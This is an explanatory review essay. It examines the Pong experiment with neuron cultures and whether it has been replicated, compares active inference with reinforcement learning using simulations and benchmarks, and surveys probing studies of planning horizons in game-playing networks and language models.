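Critics objected more to the study's title than to its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim that the neurons showed intelligent and sentient behaviour. An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre had already described the results as interesting but "simple" circuit responses.

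Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense, much as "surprise" in this theory means surprisal. They also acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics had identified. Such work was under way by around 1999, when Steve Potter's laboratory began connecting cultured neurons to robots and simulated animals.

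The 2022 paper defines sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A culture that changes its responses with experience meets that definition, and so would many simple learning systems. A year later, Friston and colleagues adopted a definition that requires planning, which none of the Pong controls tests for. They suggested, based on a computer simulation, that the cultures might meet this definition.

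### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent laboratory appears to have published either an exact replication of the Pong result or a failed attempt at one. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares cultures with deep reinforcement learning, but it uses the same system as the Pong experiment, so it isn't an independent check.

The nearest outside evidence comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz, where researchers trained small balls of mouse brain tissue to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that an algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate whenever performance fell below its recent average. The tissue reached proficient control in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times the rate with random stimulation or none. The improvement vanished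 after about 45 minutes of inactivity. This supports the general finding that feedback can train living neurons, but not the idea that unpredictability trains them, because the corrective signal was a burst of high-frequency pulses to selected neurons.

Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong study, has since worked with the Honda Research Institute on a different task. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures navigate a simulated grid by following something like a scent. They tested about 1,300 configurations of the link between neurons and computer over more than 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently led to learning. With those 12, the cultures outperformed a standard reinforcement learning program that had the same amount of practice. Fewer than 1% of the configurations worked, which suggests that learning depends heavily on details the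 free energy principle doesn't specify.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a hybrid system is learning. In a later demonstration with the video game Doom, trainable software translated the neurons' activity into moves, and its developer warned that the software might be learning the game by itself. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran the software without neurons and found that it did much worse when random noise or silence replaced its structured input signal. So the software was using its input, but a test without neurons can't show that neurons learn. This problem affects the Pong study less because the regions that controlled the paddle were fixed in advance.

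### Which artificial networks does the method cover?

The forecasting method depends on activity and connections both changing in the direction that lowers the same cost function. The 2023 study used a single layer of units. Isomura and colleagues had earlier extended the mathematics to networks that act, in which a delayed signal adjusts Hebbian learning. Isomura describes a two-layer version in which the signal is a risk, Γ, between 0 and 1, and each change in an action's connections is multiplied by 1 − 2Γ. The network strengthens the link between the situation and the action it took if the outcome is safe, and weakens it if the outcome is bad. Reward-modulated learning rules have much the same form, so a good fit wouldn't by itself favour active inference over reinforcement learning.

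*Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* simulates a network of this type that learns to reach for a target with an arm, with risk defined by the distance from the target. The framework can therefore run on an artificial agent, though the designers built this agent to follow the theory.

Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each weight contributed. The equivalence doesn't generally hold for them. Suppose a unit with untrained connections has an activity of 0.8 when its input is 1, but the correct activity is 0. Backpropagation lowers the weight in proportion to the error, by 0.8 times the learning rate. The rule Isomura and colleagues derive doesn't use the correct activity. It raises the weight by 0.3 times the learning rate, because the input and the unit were both active.

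A network's activity alone can't reveal what its trainers want. For example, engineers could give two copies of a network the same starting weights and inputs, but plan to reward one for hiding from a pike and the other for feeding. Before the first update, their activity is identical, so the method reconstructs the same cost function for both, even though training will change their weights in different ways.

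| Network | Does the specific equivalence apply? |
|---|---|
| One layer with Hebbian learning and a balancing term that limits growth | Yes, for the model fitted to the cultures |
| Two recurrent layers with actions and risk-modulated Hebbian learning | Yes |
| Recurrent network trained by backpropagation | Not in general, because activity and weights need not follow one cost |
| Any network with frozen weights | At most for its activity, since there is no weight change to forecast |

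The complete class theorem still allows some Bayesian description of most trained networks, but it doesn't supply a learning rule that researchers could use to make a forecast. Isomura and colleagues mention backpropagation only to say that it is biologically implausible and that their networks might offer an alternative.

### Running the test on a small agent

The protocol is still worth trying on artificial agents because an engineer knows the true training loss and can read every weight, whereas both were hidden in the cultures.

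A suitable agent might be a simulated fish controlled by a few dozen recurrent units. Each second, a pike that is present stays with probability 0.9, and one that is absent stays away with the same probability. The fish sees noisy shadows and can hide or feed. This adds the actions and state transitions that the rat cultures lacked. An experimenter could train one version of the fish with the risk-modulated Hebbian rule and another with backpropagation.

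For each version, the experimenter would fit the activity equation to the first tenth of training, reconstruct the cost and forecast the remaining weight changes. The experimenter should group the units using only early data and include new sequences of shadows in the later tests. The experimenter would compare the forecast with the assumption that weights stop changing, a simple Hebbian rule, and backpropagation on the true loss, which sets an upper limit. The experimenter could also imitate the drugs by shifting the units' thresholds by a known amount, after first recording how much this should impair learning.

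It is better to compare the directions in which the reconstructed cost and the true loss push the weights than to compare the two costs directly, because costs can differ in scale and still drive the same learning. A cosine near 1 between these directions means the reconstruction is good, and a cosine near 0 means it gives no information about learning. Integrating an equation for activity also leaves an unknown term that depends only on the weights. Isomura and colleagues treat this term as negligible, an assumption that nobody could check in the cultures but that this comparison would check.

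The Hebbian fish tests the method itself. If the reconstruction fails there, the fitting procedure is at fault, because the theory guarantees an answer for that fish. If it succeeds there and fails on the backpropagation fish, the success with rat neurons becomes more informative, because we would know that the method does not fit every learner. If the method forecasts both fish equally well despite their different learning rules, a good forecast is weak evidence about how a network learns, whether the network is living or simulated.

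## Do agents built to minimise free energy behave differently from reinforcement learners?

An engineer who builds an agent to minimise free energy knows its generative model, its preferences and its rule for choosing actions, and doesn't have to infer them from recordings. If such an agent learns to play Pong, minimising free energy is enough to produce that behaviour. But a cell culture or a language model that plays Pong might do so through a different mechanism. To tell the mechanisms apart, an experimenter needs a task on which agents that minimise free energy act differently from agents that maximise reward.

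### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

Friston and colleagues used three simulations to illustrate the difference between sentient behaviour, which depends on planning, and intentional behaviour, which also aims at a chosen end state.

One was a miniature Pong, modelled on the experiment with living cultures. A ball bounced diagonally in a box 5 units wide and 6 high, and the agent received 30 on-or-off signals, one for each position. Whenever the paddle missed the ball, the signals became random. At first the agent did not know how the signals related to the state of the game, but it learned that misses led to states with unpredictable signals. Such states have high ambiguity and therefore high expected free energy, so the agent moved the paddle to avoid them. It missed the ball for the first 150 steps, then produced rallies of up to seven hits.

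Nobody rewarded the agent for hitting the ball, but it had the help of a model built on the assumption that the game goes through 40 hidden states in a fixed cycle. In a box this size, the ball repeats its horizontal motion every 8 steps and its vertical motion every 10, so it repeats its whole path every 40. The agent had to learn what each state looked like, but not that there was a cycle or how long it was.

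In a wider, shallower box, the agent never managed more than four hits in a row, because it looked only a short way ahead and foresaw misses too late to prevent them. Friston and colleagues then gave it the goal of reaching any state where the paddle hits the ball. After about three minutes of simulated time, it played fluently.

A goal of this kind works by ruling out moves. Suppose a fish in pool A wants to reach pool D. A leads to B, B leads to C and to a dead end, E, and C leads to D. Working backwards from D, the fish marks C as one step away, B as two, and A and E as three. From A it must move to B, and from B to C, because moving to E would take it further from D and so carries a heavy penalty. At each pool the fish compares only its next moves. The marking needs only a yes-or-no table of which states lead to which, so it is very fast. Friston and colleagues used this method to plan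 64 moves ahead within milliseconds. However, it works only if the table is accurate and the goal is exact.

In the maze, the agent could sense only whether its current square was white or black, and it preferred white. Before it had a goal, it explored unvisited squares first because they offered the most information. After 256 steps it knew the maze well enough to plan, and the researchers gave it a target. When its preference for white was mild (odds of about 3 to 1), it took a shortcut across a black square. When the preference was stronger (about 55 to 1), it took a route of about 20 steps with no black squares.

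In one version of the Tower of Hanoi, four coloured balls sit on three pillars, which allows 360 arrangements. Two agents each attempted 100 problems, with 12 moves allowed per problem, and both evaluated only their next move. One agent merely preferred outcomes resembling the target, and it failed every problem that needed five or more moves. The other had the target as a goal state and solved all 100.

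### Can reinforcement learning explain these results?

The simulations do not test Friston and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can't explain such behaviour, because they compare active inference agents only with one another. The claim relies mainly on a contrast with model-free methods.

A fairer comparison on the Tower of Hanoi would use a reinforcement learner that plans with the same table of moves. Working backwards from a goal is the basis of dynamic programming, a standard way to find the actions that earn the most reward, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their method draws on it. The puzzle has only 360 arrangements, so a dynamic programming agent that receives a small penalty for each move until it reaches the target would also solve every problem.

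Friston and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning defines goals through a reward function, whereas their agent's goals are hidden states. But a reward can depend on hidden states too. They also write that the Pong agent with goals does not optimise any reward or cost, although their method assigns a high cost to states that lead away from the goal. Telling an agent which states count as hits gives it much the same information as rewarding it for hits.

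The Pong agent without goals is a better case for active inference, since nobody specified that missing was bad. As with the living cultures, a reinforcement learning theorist could treat unpredictable input as a punishment, but would have to choose to add that penalty, whereas it is already part of active inference.

### Low free energy on a racetrack

Minimising free energy well does not guarantee success at a task. Langer and colleagues trained agents on a racetrack, running 1,000 agents of each model size for 50,000 steps. Each agent had two wheels, two wall sensors and a model with two, three or four binary hidden variables. An agent that touched a wall could only turn on the spot until it faced away. An agent's success rate was the share of steps it spent clear of the walls.

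Agents with lower free energy were barely more successful at driving. A strong link would have shown up as a strongly negative correlation between free energy and success, but the rank correlation was 0.02 for agents with two hidden variables, −0.06 for three and −0.07 for four, and the linear correlation was never stronger than −0.11. A few agents had very low free energy and almost no success. Excluding agents with a success rate below 2% strengthened the linear correlations to between −0.20 and −0.31, but free energy still accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in success.

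The theory's definitions suggest how an agent could fail with such low free energy. These agents' preference for avoiding walls affects only how they choose actions. The model that predicts their observations learns whatever usually happens, including being stuck. If a stuck agent has learned to expect contact with the wall with probability 0.99, each further contact has a surprisal of only 0.01 nats. An agent that drives well but gives its actual sensor readings a probability of 0.7 has a surprisal of 0.36 nats. Under a model that gave contact a probability of 0.01, the stuck agent's surprisal would be 4.61 nats at every step.

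The racetrack result is therefore evidence against treating variational free energy as a measure of how well an agent is doing, but not against the free energy principle, which would describe the stuck agents too. It is also weak evidence about expected free energy, because the correlations concern observations the agents had already received, not the possible futures they were comparing.

The agents that learned every part of their model at once ended up repeating a single turn, which is a bigger problem for active inference as an engineering method. They followed learning rules from the active inference literature but succeeded only after the researchers made the learning problem easier. Whether minimising free energy is enough to produce a behaviour can depend on the knowledge the agent starts with.

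### Reward plus curiosity

Expected free energy looks much more like reward once its terms are rearranged. If the agent's beliefs are exact and its preferences concern observations, risk plus ambiguity equals

G(u) = −E_Q[ ln P(o | c) ] − I(s; o | u)

The logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability serves as its reward, so the first term is the negative of expected reward. The second term, I, is the information about the hidden state s that the agent expects to gain from observation o if it takes action u.

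In the earlier example, a fish chooses between a bay where temperature reveals depth and one where it doesn't. The expected reward is −1.204 in both. The first bay offers 0.193 nats of information and the second offers none, so G is 1.011 in the first and 1.204 in the second. A reinforcement learner with the same rewards and a bonus equal to the expected information gain would rank the bays, and any other set of actions, in the same order as an agent that minimises G.

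The size of the bonus doesn't separate the theories either. Doubling the rewards halves the relative weight of information, and an active inference modeller can do the same by sharpening preferences. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, accept this connection if log probabilities count as rewards. In their version, which measures risk over hidden states, expected free energy bounds reward plus information gain but doesn't exactly equal it.

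Reinforcement learning researchers reached similar mathematics through control as inference, which chooses actions by inferring which ones would be likely if things went well. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) write in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* that it would be misleading to separate active inference sharply from reinforcement learning. They cite Millidge's finding that control as inference and active inference differ mainly in how they encode goals.

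Some advocates still expect a practical difference. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that active inference could free engineers from designing rewards. In one example, a laboratory assistant is told to finish a test efficiently, but the mixture unexpectedly turns acidic. A reward maximiser might rush to add a strong base and cause a dangerous splash, while an active inference agent that prefers to avoid spills would measure the acidity first. But somebody has to give the agent that preference, and could as easily penalise a reward maximiser for spills. A reward maximiser that plans under uncertainty would then have a reason to measure first too.

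*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that conventional learning cannot capture expected information gain because the gain depends on the agent's beliefs, which change with experience. On this view, no fixed mapping from observations to actions could be right. This is a good argument against an agent that responds only to its current observation, but it is much weaker against a network with memory, which could learn to estimate the value of information from the whole history of observations. Small transformers have already learned to track beliefs in this way.

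### Does curiosity follow from the free energy principle?

Da Costa and colleagues say that curiosity follows from the free energy principle, which would make it more than a bonus that designers choose to add. In their account, at the scale of classical mechanics, the probability of a path of internal and active states is proportional to e raised to minus its expected free energy.

An engineer might instead extend variational free energy to the future by averaging it over the observations the agent predicts. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calculates this average exactly. The result is the risk over hidden states plus the entropy, or spread, of the predicted observations. If the fish's preferences are the same in both bays, so are these two quantities, and the fish no longer favours the informative bay.

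Kenny shows that the usual formula depends on assuming that future observations won't change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. This is strange because the formula favours observations that change beliefs, and the assumption, taken literally, would make the information gain zero. Kenny's calculation shows that simply averaging free energy over the future doesn't produce curiosity. It doesn't refute Da Costa and colleagues, who start from the statistics of paths.

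Kenny also derives a form of active inference that doesn't use expected free energy. The agent minimises a single divergence between its approximate beliefs and its model of the world for both perception and action. For perception, this divergence is the variational free energy. For action, it reduces to the risk over hidden states, so the agent has no immediate reason to prefer either bay. Finding no curiosity in an experiment would therefore be evidence against the usual form of active inference but not against Kenny's.

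Another approach keeps expected free energy but tries to derive it from inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) states that if all behaviour comes from minimising variational free energy, choosing actions should not require a separately engineered search. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) works out what has to be added to achieve this ideal.

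An agent that plans by plain inference is too optimistic. A fish that assumes it will end up fed may infer that the pike will happen to be away, which the fish cannot bring about. One correction removes this optimism and leaves an agent that maximises expected reward. Nuijten and colleagues have to add three further entropy terms to turn that agent into one that minimises expected free energy. Their mathematics shows where expected free energy fits among planning objectives, but it also means that curiosity has to be added to variational free energy and does not follow from minimising it.

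### Paying for information

Nuijten and colleagues tested these objectives in three grid worlds whose layout or contents the agent didn't fully know. In Frozen Lake, the agent could spend a step switching on a scanner that made holes in the ice easier to detect. In RockSample, it could check whether a rock was good before deciding whether to collect it. In Wumpus World, it could take a closer reading of signs of nearby dangers. The averages are over 1,000 attempts:

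| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk only | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, the full planner retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, while the others went straight to the exit without checking any rocks. The information terms clearly helped, but the reward planner was a weak baseline. All the planners held their beliefs about the layout fixed while planning, so the reward planner couldn't account for how checking a rock would improve its later choices.

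Suppose a good rock is worth 1, a bad one is worth −2, and the two are equally likely. Collecting an unchecked rock has an expected value of −0.5. An agent that checks perfectly and collects only good rocks can expect 0.5, so a reward maximiser that anticipates using the answer would give up as much as 0.5 to check first. RockSample comes from earlier research on planners of this kind. Giving up reward for usable information is therefore not distinctive of active inference.

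The choice between bays is a better test if the fish can never use what it learns, because a pure reward maximiser should then give up no reward for the information. A standard active inference agent should give up reward in proportion to the amount of information it gets. A second informative bay, where cold has probability 0.9 in deep water and 0.1 in shallow water, would provide 0.368 nats instead of 0.193, so such an agent should give up about 1.9 times as much reward. The experimenter could use the fish's choices with the first bay to estimate how much it values information, then use that estimate to predict its choices with the second.

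This test could also rule out some curiosity bonuses. If a reinforcement learner gets a bonus for prediction errors, it should favour the bay where temperature reveals nothing. Even after it learns how deep the water is, its expected surprisal there remains 0.693 nats, compared with 0.500 in the informative bay. But no choice of bay could distinguish an active inference agent from a reinforcement learner with a bonus for expected information gain, because both would maximise the same quantity. An experimenter would have to look inside the agent, or know how its designers built it.

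### Larger agents

Early attempts to scale up active inference used deep networks to represent beliefs and choose actions. Millidge tested such an agent on three standard control tasks, averaging over five runs of each. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole, an ordinary actor–critic agent learned faster at first, but the active inference agent eventually did better. It also beat two standard methods on Acrobot, a two-jointed swinging arm. But a simple policy gradient method beat it by a wide margin on Lunar Lander, and Millidge could not identify why.

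These results show that active inference can compete with basic reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the effect of planning or curiosity. Millidge classed this agent as model-free, so it might count as reactive by Friston's definitions. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) also develops a model-free approach, but notes that most practical active inference agents still rely on a learned model of the world. An active inference agent therefore doesn't necessarily plan.

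AXIOM does plan. Researchers at VERSES, a company where Friston also holds a post, developed it with university colleagues. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that divides a game screen into objects, learns how they move and interact, and plays out possible futures before acting. It learns from a reward signal, and its planner adds an information gain term to the predicted reward. The researchers designed ten simple games and gave every agent 10,000 steps in each. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free reinforcement learner, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model. The scores are averages over ten runs:

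| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

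AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of them in two. It did worse than both in Cross and Drive, according to its developers' figures, although they write that it matched or beat them in every game. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

The column without information gain matters more for the theory. Removing this curiosity term turns AXIOM into a reward planner, and its average score rose in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences are within the variation between runs, though the gains in Cross and Drive are larger. The developers explain that curiosity can lead the agent into states that are informative but reduce its reward. Curiosity did help in Bounce.

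AXIOM's lead over its rivals therefore seems to come mainly from its model, which assumes from the start that the world consists of objects with simple patterns of motion. When the developers removed the step that merges similar parts of the model, the score in Gold fell from 190 to 45. A reinforcement learner could use such a model too. Tests shared by many groups would also help. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a Pong-like benchmark with continuous movements and attributes a gap in active inference research to the lack of a common benchmark.

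Dutta and colleagues use active inference to decide when a language model agent should ask for more information. In one experiment, a model had to write a product description in a style it didn't know. A separate rule determined whether to use extra tokens to ask about the format, length or tone before the model wrote. On 24 test tasks, 37.5% of the descriptions were acceptable with the best version of the rule, compared with 4.2% without questions, but the rule used about twice as many tokens.

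That rule gave questions about tone a quarter of the weight of questions about format, and the automatic grader didn't check tone at all. A purely curious agent would have valued information about tone and format equally, since it began equally uncertain about both.

Dutta and colleagues also had seven language models play a form of Twenty Questions, in which they identified a hidden item by asking about its attributes. All the information was relevant to the task, and the researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly, using dynamic programming to minimise the expected number of questions over the whole game. The models narrowed down the possibilities but asked more questions than necessary. A one-step active inference agent would choose the question with the greatest immediate information gain here, which isn't always optimal either.

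## How can temporal depth be measured in trained agents, and do they have it?

A player of Twenty Questions can do well by looking only one question ahead, so good play doesn't reveal how far ahead the player looks. The same problem arises when testing trained agents. Friston takes the mark of agency to be a model that covers the future consequences of one's own actions, and to test an agent for such a model, an experimenter has to break the idea into measurable parts.

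An agent has temporal depth if it represents outcomes more than one step ahead, both for the actions it takes and for those it doesn't, and if these representations affect what it does. Its horizon is the greatest number of steps ahead at which all of this holds. For example, a fish at a fork in a channel has a horizon of at least two steps if it represents what lies beyond the next bend in each branch and turns left because of the difference.

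An agent can represent slow changes without having temporal depth. *'Seeing the Dark'* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) describes perception as a hierarchy in which higher levels represent more abstract states over longer timescales. A fish's lower levels might track ripples while its higher levels track the tide. To choose an action, the fish also needs beliefs about several possible actions and what each would bring about. If it tracks the tide perfectly but never compares two routes, it has layered perception without temporal depth.

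The length of the tasks an AI system can finish is also a poor measure of temporal depth. A fish can swim upstream for a week by always turning towards the stronger smell, and a coding agent can work for hours by fixing whichever error message appears next. Foresight often helps with long tasks, but finishing one doesn't alone show whether the agent used foresight or made a long run of good local decisions.

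### Telling a planner from a creature of habit

In revaluation, a method from animal psychology, the experimenter changes something distant and checks whether the agent's first choice changes before any practice.

Suppose a fish has learned that the left channel leads to a reef with ten shrimps and the right channel to a sandbar with six. If it only stores a value for each turn, it has 10 for left and 6 for right. The experimenter now removes the shrimps from the reef, puts the fish directly there, and then returns it to the fork. A fish that plans will turn right, because it can work out that left leads to the empty reef. A fish that only stores values will turn left, because it hasn't made that turn since the shrimps disappeared and so hasn't updated the turn's value.

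An agent could also pass this test by storing where each turn eventually leads and looking up what is there now. To rule out this shortcut, the experimenter can leave the shrimps where they are and switch the channels beyond the fork, so that the left one leads to the sandbar. The experimenter then releases the fish halfway down each channel to let it discover the switch. Back at the fork, an agent that has stored "left ends at the reef" still turns left, while an agent that links the steps together turns right. The experimenter can measure the horizon by repeating the test with the change further and further from the fork.

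Revaluation doesn't show when the agent looked ahead. The fish might have revised its stored values as soon as it discovered the switch, and then acted from habit at the fork. To find out, the experimenter has to decode future states from the agent's activations and then alter those activations.

Decoding alone is weak evidence of temporal depth. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning. As with beliefs, a network may also never use what a probe can decode, so the experimenter has to alter the activations too.

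| Test | What a pass rules out | What else could explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Change a distant outcome | Choice by stored action values alone | A stored record of where each action ends |
| Change a distant transition | Stored values and stored end points | Values that the agent revised before the choice |
| Decode future states | Activations with no information about the future | Predictable surroundings, or information the agent doesn't use |
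| Alter the decoded states | Information that has no effect on action | An edit that triggers the action directly, without changing a plan |

None of these directly shows that the agent represents the outcomes of actions it doesn't take. An experimenter can test this in an artificial agent by copying the agent and its surroundings, forcing the copy to take an action the original didn't take, and recording what happens. If a probe can predict the recorded outcome from the original agent's activations, the agent has information about the outcome of an action it didn't take.

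### A network that learned to plan

The most thorough evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some pushes can't be undone, so a careless one can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure, and learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. It performs three rounds of computation before each move.

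The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the activations at the corresponding location in the network and had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

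These paths grew over successive rounds of computation, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds, the decoded paths became more accurate. The network also solved more puzzles with this extra time, a benefit that appeared at about the same point in training as the decodable paths.

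To test whether the paths affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 25 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections expanded each set to 200 levels. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers edited its activations so that they represented "never" on squares along the short route and represented a move onto the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

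| Layer edited | Player's route: probe edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits in the player levels did surprisingly well on average, but their success varied greatly between edits. The contrast is clearest for the box's route in the third layer. The researchers reapplied the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment shows that the network follows the altered representation, but not that it would keep to a new plan after a single edit.

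The network therefore represents events well beyond its next move, and these representations affect its choices. Evidence that it represents alternatives is weaker, because the probes decode what the player will do, not what would happen if it acted differently. Bush and colleagues do show cases in which the activations first represent a shorter route and then switch to a longer one because the first is blocked, which seems to be evaluation of a rejected option. A stronger test would be to train a probe on copies of the game in which the player's moves are forced.

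They also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which it hadn't encountered in training. This resembles the switched channels, except that the network can see the new wall and doesn't have to combine what it sees with anything it remembers.

The result undermines Friston and colleagues' classification of model-free reinforcement learning as reactive. This network learned by a model-free method, yet it appears to form and evaluate plans, so the training method doesn't determine whether a network plans. The way it works backwards from the targets also resembles the method that Friston's group built into its own goal-directed agents.

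The result doesn't support the claim that agents minimise free energy. The network learned from reward, and Sokoban has no hidden information or chance events, so curiosity would make no difference to the moves. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man and in another kind of network, but they leave open whether trained agents generally learn to plan.

### Rhymes and articles

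A language model's actions are the tokens it writes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before starting the line that ends with it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main example. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The activations at the end of the first line already represented "rabbit". When the Anthropic researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the representation of an unrelated word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

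"Habit" was also active as a candidate before the line began, which is the nearest thing in this research to a representation of an action the model didn't take. But this activation doesn't show that the model compared what would follow from each word. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from a few examples in a single model that outsiders can't inspect.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning of this kind. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). They tested five openly available Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant".

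All the models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Turning off the features that represented the later word made the models worse at choosing "an". In cases where the models got "an" wrong, making these features five times stronger greatly improved their choices, while strengthening random features didn't help. This counts as real planning by the paper's definition, but only one word ahead.

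Rhyming couplets require a longer horizon, and the studies disagree about them. Hanna and Ameisen edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without an edit. With the edit in place, the model was equally likely to finish with the new rhyme whether it continued from the line it had written under the edit or from its original line, so the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it more likely. The researchers concluded that there was forward planning but little backward planning.

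Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and concluded that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. In one test, they showed the model only the second line of each couplet, with the last word removed, and asked it to supply that word. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have favoured that rhyme.

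Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the edit in place while the model finished the line, so a strong push towards a rhyme could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both the edit and the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but it doesn't show when the planning began. A model that settles on "night" only three words before the end and writes "in the night" will pass. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger models that appear to plan short phrases like this.

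The position of the edit also affects whether a changed rhyme is evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues used whichever position had the largest effect, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. An edit at the last word may only change the model's stored representation of that word. If the model retrieves that representation of "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme, editing it will change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing.

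Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the rhyme word and the line break after it in more than ten models from three families. They used activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one rhyme into a run with another. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer switched the rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, patching the line break had almost no effect, although probes could decode the rhyme there. Patching the rhyme word did switch the rhyme in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Most of these models therefore seem to retrieve the rhyme from that earlier word as they generate the line. Even in Gemma, the line break might hold only a copy of the sound to match. Showing that it holds a plan would require evidence that the words leading up to the new rhyme adapt to it.

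This is a reason not to measure the horizon by decoding alone. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures how well activations in two smaller models predict tokens at increasing distances, and treats successful prediction as a sign of forward planning. By that standard, all the models Ma and Rui tested would count as planning at the line break.

In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes could predict the next few tokens, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Predicting exact words is a demanding test of planning, though, because a person can plan an argument without choosing the words. There is also evidence that assistants settle on a topic before they write the first word.

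### Does planning grow with scale?

Both the ability to choose "an" and the amount of rhyme information at the line break increase with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, Ma and Rui's probes were 0.11 more accurate at the line break than at the next token in the smallest model, and 0.38 more accurate in the largest. But only one large model clearly used this information, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The largest model in these studies had 70 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, which might plan considerably further ahead.

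Training probably also matters. During pre-training, a model predicts the next word of a text that someone else wrote. If it fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning on text the model writes itself, because a poor choice of article would then make the rest of the sentence harder. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports that training language models to run their hidden states several steps ahead before writing a token improves their performance on Sudoku and similar planning tasks, so ordinary next-token training evidently doesn't teach them all the foresight they could use.

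### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this reasoning is already present in a model's activations. They trained probes on 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained specifically on those tasks.

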